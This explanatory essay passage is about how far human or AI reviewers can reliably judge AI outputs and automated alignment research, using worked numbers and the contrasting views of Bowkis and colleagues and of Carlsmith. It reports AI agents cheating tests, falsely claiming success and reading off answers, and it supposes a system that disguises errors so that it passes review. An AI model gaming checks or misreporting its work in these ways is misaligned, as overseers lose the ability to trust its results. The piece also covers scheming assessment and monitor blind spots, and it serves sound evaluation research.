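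Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each reviewer independently missed two thirds of the 90 slow errors, about 40 would get past two reviewers and 27 past three. If a shared mistaken assumption made every reviewer miss the same 60 errors, adding reviewers would catch none of them. The reviewers' agreement could then easily be mistaken for evidence that their marks are correct.

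Training on the reviewers' marks makes this worse. For example, it might eliminate four fifths of the errors that reviewers notice and none of the errors they would make themselves.

| | Errors reviewers notice | Errors they share | True accuracy | Accuracy in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 | 60 | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| After training | 13 | 60 | 92.7% | 98.7% |

The system has improved, but reviewers now miss 82% of its errors, up from 48%. The true error rate used to be about twice the reported rate and is now more than five times the reported rate. The system might also learn to disguise errors. If it had disguised 26 of the 52 errors that no longer show up in the review, instead of eliminating them, the review would still report 98.7% accuracy, but the true accuracy would be 90.1%.

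To estimate how many errors reviewers miss, an auditor can plant known errors among the outputs. Suppose reviewers pass 93.5% of all outputs and 48% of the planted errors, and never reject a right output. The correction for a fallible machine judge then also works for them, and gives an accuracy of (0.935 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 87.5%. But this requires planted errors that are as hard to notice as the system's own. If they are easier and reviewers pass only 20% of them, the corrected figure is 91.9%, which is still too high. Nobody can deliberately plant a mistake that the whole field shares, because they would first have to recognise it as a mistake. Choi and colleagues list noise in human labels among the things their audit framework doesn't fully model.

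### Research that people judge badly

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that errors like these could mislead people about the safety of advanced AI. It considers a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each generation of agents would help to assess whether the next one is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden objective. The paper argues that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

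The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a picture contains a bus. On others, which the paper calls hard to supervise, human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what laboratory tests of honesty imply about a much more capable model, since nobody can safely put that model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens.

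Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to collect where reviewers miss them, because training on human approval removes the errors that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce work quickly, and reviewers are likely to miss more when they have a lot to check.

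Even if every study is sound, people can combine the results badly. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 1 in 10 billion. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of model behaviour, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten mislead if it is false. Then the chance that they all mislead is at least 5%. A random audit of the ten studies wouldn't reveal this risk unless the auditors questioned the shared theory.

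Bowkis and colleagues cite some recent failures. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. This is good evidence that AI agents produce misleading work on hard tasks. We can't infer much from it about how many errors reviewers miss, because somebody caught all of these failures. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, so their claim about undetected errors is mainly a prediction.

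Developers could try to solve this problem by training agents on questions with known answers and hoping that the skill carries over. Language models have already beaten human experts at predicting some experimental results. But suppose developers train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design a better one. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent could predict their results perfectly without learning much about honesty. To find out whether the skill had carried over, the developers would have to judge the new test, which they couldn't do reliably in the first place.

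Science often corrects such misjudgements eventually. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues don't want to rely on this process for AI safety, because developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

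### Carlsmith's case for empirical research

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. Ordinary science involves vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or a hypothesis fits the data, but experiments and mathematics help test the answers. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and futurism, people can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

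Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is ordinary science. Researchers train a model in a certain way, observe what it does, and test competing explanations with further experiments. They can run those experiments at computer speed and inspect the model's internals, whereas neuroscientists have much less access to a brain. People have evaluated physics and biology fairly well without a single measure of success, so he expects them to manage with this kind of research too. He is also aiming for AI researchers that match the best human experts, and their work should be easier to check than a superintelligence's.

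He then argues that automated empirical research could help with conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't evaluate string theory themselves, can use the model to reach those results. Researchers could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see which methods help readers find them. If a method worked in cases with a known answer, people would have some reason to trust it elsewhere.

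Carlsmith acknowledges that this may not be enough. A case that an AI system is safe is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. Mistakes may also be more serious than in other fields, because a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after a mistaken safety assessment.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides agree that some alignment research is easy to evaluate and that the final safety assessment isn't. They disagree about how much can be concluded from trusting the easier work. Bowkis and colleagues stress that even routine experiments involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a transcript, and that these affect the larger conclusion. Carlsmith argues that all empirical science involves similar judgements and has still made progress.

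Carlsmith suggests training a model on problems of difficulty 1 and checking whether it does well at difficulty 2, as evidence about how it will do at difficulty 3, where nobody can mark the answers. Bowkis and colleagues address the general approach of reasoning from easier problems to harder ones. They argue that without marks for the hardest problems, developers need either a theory that reliably predicts how skills carry over or a better way to judge the hard task.

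Recent experiments support Carlsmith on research with a measurable goal. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to get a strong model to learn as much as possible from a weaker teacher. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. Some of them tried to cheat, for example by running code to read off answers they were supposed to predict, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

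In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For all ten, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour and human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favours the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

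Chen and colleagues also found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs, but they may have missed some. The monitor that approved each method's code was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so the two could well have shared blind spots. The unseen tests are better protection because they don't depend on the monitor's judgement.

Chen and colleagues say that their study doesn't cover the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Stronger evidence would come from tasks where somebody knows the answer but the reviewers don't, as in Carlsmith's string-theory test. Bowkis and colleagues propose two other tests. Agents could continue completed research projects whose results came out after the agents' training ended, or one team could hide errors in a set of papers while another tried to find them. Carlsmith's plan would look much weaker if reviewers with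 AI help still missed most of the hidden errors, and stronger if they found nearly all of them. Even then, applying the result to questions with no known answer would be an extrapolation.

### Other tasks and later years

A random sample provides evidence only about the population it came from, even if every output in it is graded correctly. Anthropic's agents developed their methods on chat tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and the second-best made coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic suggests this may be partly because the trial was limited. An auditor could not have predicted these results from the chat tasks, even by measuring performance on them perfectly.

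The owner can easily correct for some changes using last year's audit. If slow outputs grow from 30% to 60% of the running example's workload next year, and accuracy on each kind stays the same, overall accuracy falls from 87.5% to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%.

A new kind of task is harder to account for, because the old audit could not have sampled it. If such tasks make up 20% of next year's outputs and nothing else changes, the old audit implies an overall accuracy between 0.8 × 87.5% = 70%, if every new output is wrong, and 90%, if every one is right. The same formula applies to outputs that nobody can settle, but here a new audit can measure accuracy on the new tasks. Until then, applying the old result to a new population requires a further argument, as Mansouri points out about tail risk.

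### What the owner can report

With 100 unsettled outputs, the owner of the running example has three honest options, assuming that experts marked the other 900 correctly.

| Option | Claim | What readers have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim | 89.4% of the 900 outputs that experts can settle are right | Nothing about the other 100 |
| Report bounds | Between 80.5% and 90.5% of all 1,000 are right | Nothing about the other 100 |
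| Extrapolate | 87.5% of all 1,000 are right | Unsettled slow outputs are right as often as settled ones |

The narrow claim is precise, but readers may take it for the system's overall accuracy. The owner could also manipulate it by deciding which outputs are unsettleable after seeing the marks. If the owner reclassified 40 wrong outputs as unsettleable, the reported accuracy would rise to 805 / 860, or 93.6%. The upper bound would rise to 94.5%, while the lower bound would stay at 80.5%. To prevent this, the owner can set the rule for what counts as settled before the experts start, and publish how many outputs failed it.

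Extrapolation gives the single figure that many readers want, and it may be the only useful option when most outputs are unsettled. The owner should state the assumption next to the figure and show how the result changes under less favourable assumptions. Expert guesses can help readers judge the assumption if the owner reports them separately from settled results, as Shen and colleagues do with their cardiac-arrest patients.

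Which option is enough depends on the decision. A buyer who needs at least 80% accuracy can rely on the bounds. A buyer who needs 85% has to judge whether at least 45 of the 100 unsettled outputs are likely to be right.
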